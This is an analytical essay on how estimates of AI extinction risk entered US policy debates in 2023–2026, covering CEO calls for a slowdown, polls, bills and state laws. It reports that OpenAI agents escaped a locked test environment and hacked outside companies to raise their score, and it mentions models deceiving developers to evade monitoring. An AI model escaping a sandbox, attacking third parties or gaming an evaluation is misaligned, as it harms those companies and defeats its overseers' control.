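Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favors starting with an easier topic, such as the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Later talks would cover failures of AI systems, including how to test for and report them. Xiao advises both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.

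Technical talks are a sensible start if either government still thinks the risk is too low to justify stopping. In that case, a demand for a slowdown would fail, while shared tests could raise the lower estimate and show each side what the other has learned. But if both governments are already worried enough to stop and are held back mainly by distrust of each other, spending years exchanging test methods would waste time. One government would have to ask the other directly what it would accept and how both could check it.

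A briefing on the Hugging Face break-in would be useful in both cases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. Chinese engineers already know something about it because, Xiao reports, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. American officials could present the details and take questions without asking for a concession, and each government would then know what evidence the other had seen.

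## How estimates entered policy debates from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

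The statement also didn't call for any specific action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Elon Musk signed that letter, but the heads of the three companies did not. Their estimates of the risk probably didn't change much between March and May, so the likelier explanation for their signing only the statement is that the letter asked them to give something up.

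### The events of 2026

Three years later, all three company heads publicly backed a slowdown. These were the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes letting the government block unsafe AI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents hacked other companies |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September 3 | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
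| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and three rivals back him |
| September 13 | President Trump rejects the idea |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes legislation |

The July incident began as a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

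The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 the next day. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They weren't asking for a slowdown yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People with very different estimates could sign this letter too, because having the option to slow down has little downside.

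Coxon resigned on September 8 with a long post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", though some news reports date the post one or two days earlier. It drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a part of Hubinger's reply that many reports left out, where he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that could emerge once AI starts improving itself.

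Four days later, the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m.

### Who changed position, and about what

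Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, bases his call for a slowdown on two reasons, that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. A new estimate doesn't easily explain the call, because he had already given figures of up to 25% in public in 2023 and 2025.

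Amodei had also changed his mind about what a slowdown would achieve. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

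In the decision rule *p* > *C* / (*rL*), this is a change in *r*, the share of the risk that a policy removes. Suppose Amodei put the risk at 25% throughout, and take two invented values of *r*: 2% for a pause in 2023 and 40% for a slowdown now. The pause would have lowered the total risk by half a percentage point, while the slowdown would lower it by ten points. Someone could therefore oppose the pause and support the slowdown without changing their p(doom). Amodei may also have raised his estimate, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

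In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of companies and governments change the odds. Someone who thinks this way will care more about how policy changes the risk than about how high the risk is now.

Amodei's policy views had also begun to change before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the July incident. On June 11, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reported an interview in which he proposed that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe systems.

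The incident seems to have affected Altman more. Axios describes him as a leading advocate of faster AI development, but he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's conduct changed less than his public statements did. By early September, the company had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

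Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so his support was less of a change of position than it seemed. Berkowitz, however, writes that it shocked people because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

#### Sanders, Casar and the 68%

Sanders and Casar had chosen their policy before Hubinger gave his figure. Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced their bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the US to seek international agreements to the same end. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack.

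The warnings from Anthropic's staff then gave Sanders new evidence for a policy he already supported. On September 9, he wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. The same day, the polling firm Data for Progress reported that 68% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams reported that support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

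The poll came out only a day after Hubinger's post, so most respondents had probably answered before they could have heard his figure. The result therefore provides little evidence of whether the figure persuaded anyone. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. Support for a temporary ban fell sharply in the AI Policy Institute's June poll when the alternative was safety standards, so a majority for this bill might also disappear if respondents were offered a competing proposal.

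The bill had not become law by early December. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar had begun calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

William Lawrence, a Democratic congressional nominee in Michigan, did name a level of risk he would not accept. He said he couldn't see the future, but that "even a 5% chance" of an AI-enabled bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. He was setting a limit on acceptable risk, not making a forecast. He would presumably support a pause whether the true risk was 6% or 60%, so Hubinger's exact figure would make little difference to his position.

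#### The White House

Trump's stated view of the danger did not change. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he dismissed fears of extinction on September 10 and said three days later that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president". He also sees AI as a contest with China that the US is winning, which is why he refuses a slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

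Trump's policy moved slightly. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). So Trump accepted some safety measures without accepting that the danger was real, perhaps because they required little of him. He still opposed a slowdown, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported another refusal three days later.

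Trump's allies mostly attacked the people giving the warnings rather than their estimates. In September, a memo by one of his political advisers circulated in the White House. It claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the builders of the movement's network. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, add that Amodei denies being a member. Even if the memo were right about him, that wouldn't show whether an estimate of 10% is too high.

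### Other reasons for the shift

The 10% figure has several rivals as an explanation for the events of 2026, and their timing helps to separate them.

**The incidents** explain a good deal of the shift toward regulation. Amodei, Altman and Sanders all cited the Hugging Face attack in arguments that mentioned no new survey. But the attack probably sped up a change that had already begun. Amodei wanted stronger regulation in June. On July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described the heads of the leading companies as lobbying for regulation.

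Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can benefit the leading company. Fortune (2026) had similarly noted in January that Amodei's remedies for AI risk matched the way Anthropic sets itself apart from competitors, though it did not accuse him of insincerity.

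Three of Anthropic's rivals agreed within hours, though they should have objected if protecting Anthropic's lead were the whole explanation. The big companies share a commercial interest in strict rules, because they can afford the lawyers and security teams the rules would require and start-ups can't. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that powerful companies shape rules to hold back their competitors.

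Other evidence fits the commercial explanation poorly. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei's warnings made Anthropic a target for the president's allies just before its share sale. And Hubinger, whose post some people took for marketing, also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe, which would be an odd thing to put in an advertisement. (Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that is weak evidence of what its executives believe. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so a cautious lawyer might include the warning even if everyone thought the chance was tiny.)

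On September 12, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Anthropic has since partly met that challenge. It gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei also proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

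The midterm elections on November 3 probably influenced politicians more than companies. Berkowitz wrote in September that legislators had suddenly realized they could win points by cracking down on AI, and that some were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session. The elections explain Amodei's campaign less well, because he published a second, more detailed plan four weeks after the vote.

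Anger over jobs and data centers came before the September warnings and had a clearer effect on what candidates promised. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cited a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their community. Michigan's Republican Senate nominee, Mike Rogers, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Lawrence had won his nomination in August partly by appealing to the same anger. Voters who shared it were ready to distrust AI companies when Coxon's post appeared.

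A 10% median for extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control had been public since the 2022 survey of AI researchers, and Hinton and Amodei had given figures at least as high, but none of these caused a reaction in Congress comparable to the one in September 2026. The difference was that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had now given the number when speaking about the company's own work, seven weeks after AI agents had hacked two businesses.

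Hubinger's figure seems mainly to have brought the risk to a wider audience. Sanders convened senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, and millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss the odds of human extinction. Axios suggests that the figure alarmed people because they compared 10% with the risk they would accept from an aircraft. No politician or company head in this account is on record as changing policy because the figure was 10% rather than, say, 3%.

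### How figures lose their meaning

As the estimates spread, people repeated some of them without the details needed to interpret them. In a report on Coxon's resignation, Nolan described the 10% median from the 2022 survey as close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey question had no deadline and included severe disempowerment, while Hubinger's estimate was for extinction within ten years. If the surveyed researchers meant a 10% risk spread evenly over a century, the risk in any one decade would be about 1%, so Hubinger's estimate would be at least ten times theirs. The researchers may have expected the danger to come early, which would narrow the gap, but nobody asked them about timing.

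Deadlines can also get mixed up within a single news story. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or about 2030. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk may have combined the two posts when restating Hubinger's estimate as a risk "by 2030".

The Axios article on the spread of p(doom) mixed up different outcomes. It listed Amodei's 25% beside Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates of human extinction, although Amodei had only spoken of things going "really, really badly". In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Berkowitz similarly presented this as a "doom scenario", although the world economy could recover from such an event, terrible as it would be.

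Old figures can also be mistaken for current ones. In April 2026, the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer campaign group, still listed a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. A few lines later it gave a March 2026 Ipsos result, in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. A congressional assistant who copied the larger number into a speech would be quoting what voters thought three years earlier.

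In its coverage of the poll on the Sanders–Casar bill, Common Dreams described the banned systems as able to surpass human cognition and resist shutdown. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a much broader definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, whether or not it resists shutdown. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that the best AI models of 2026 already meet the first condition. A voter who supports banning systems that resist shutdown might not support banning the AI assistant she uses at work.

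Both sides can also quote the same survey accurately and leave opposite impressions. An opponent of regulation can cite the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues because about 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A campaigner can cite it because up to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The two results are compatible, since someone who sees a 70% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction belongs in both groups.

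In 2026, those warning about AI risk used surveys more than skeptics did. Sanders relied on the testimony of AI researchers, and campaign groups circulated polls. Trump and Sacks responded with arguments about China and the AI companies' motives. The skeptics who cited surveys tended to be researchers or journalists, such as Karanam, who cited the UCL results.

### Laws that don't depend on a probability

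Some governments had already made rules about loss of control without settling how likely it is. Stix and colleagues describe three examples from 2025, two of which were in place before the events of 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI models must report to the state. Developers must report incidents that have happened, not forecasts, so the duty is the same for a company that thinks extinction is impossible and one that puts it at 25%. The law as passed counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the July break-ins, which hurt nobody, would not qualify. They might qualify under a separate category for AI models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

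The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI classifies loss of control as a "systemic risk", which companies that sign the code must assess and reduce. Each company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words, and sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. These duties apply whether or not regulators and companies agree on a probability. The drawback, to which Khlaaf and Myers West would object, is that a company can set lenient criteria.

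A third approach, in the bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss of control is. The estimate would come after the legal duty to produce it. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that the department might have to report a probability close to 100%, from which Congress could learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

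These rules can attract support from people with very different estimates because they are cheap. Suppose a reporting requirement costs $100 million and removes a thousandth of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. It is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, which even the superforecasters' estimate for this century exceeds. (The cost and the effect are invented.)

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI systems based on what they can do, so it doesn't rely on an estimate of the probability of disaster. Legislators' willingness to pass it may still depend on how likely they think disaster is, because a ban would cost far more than a reporting requirement.

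Some of the people who wrote the less demanding laws no longer think those laws are enough. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety published a joint appeal (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked AI companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing development, and wrote that such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.
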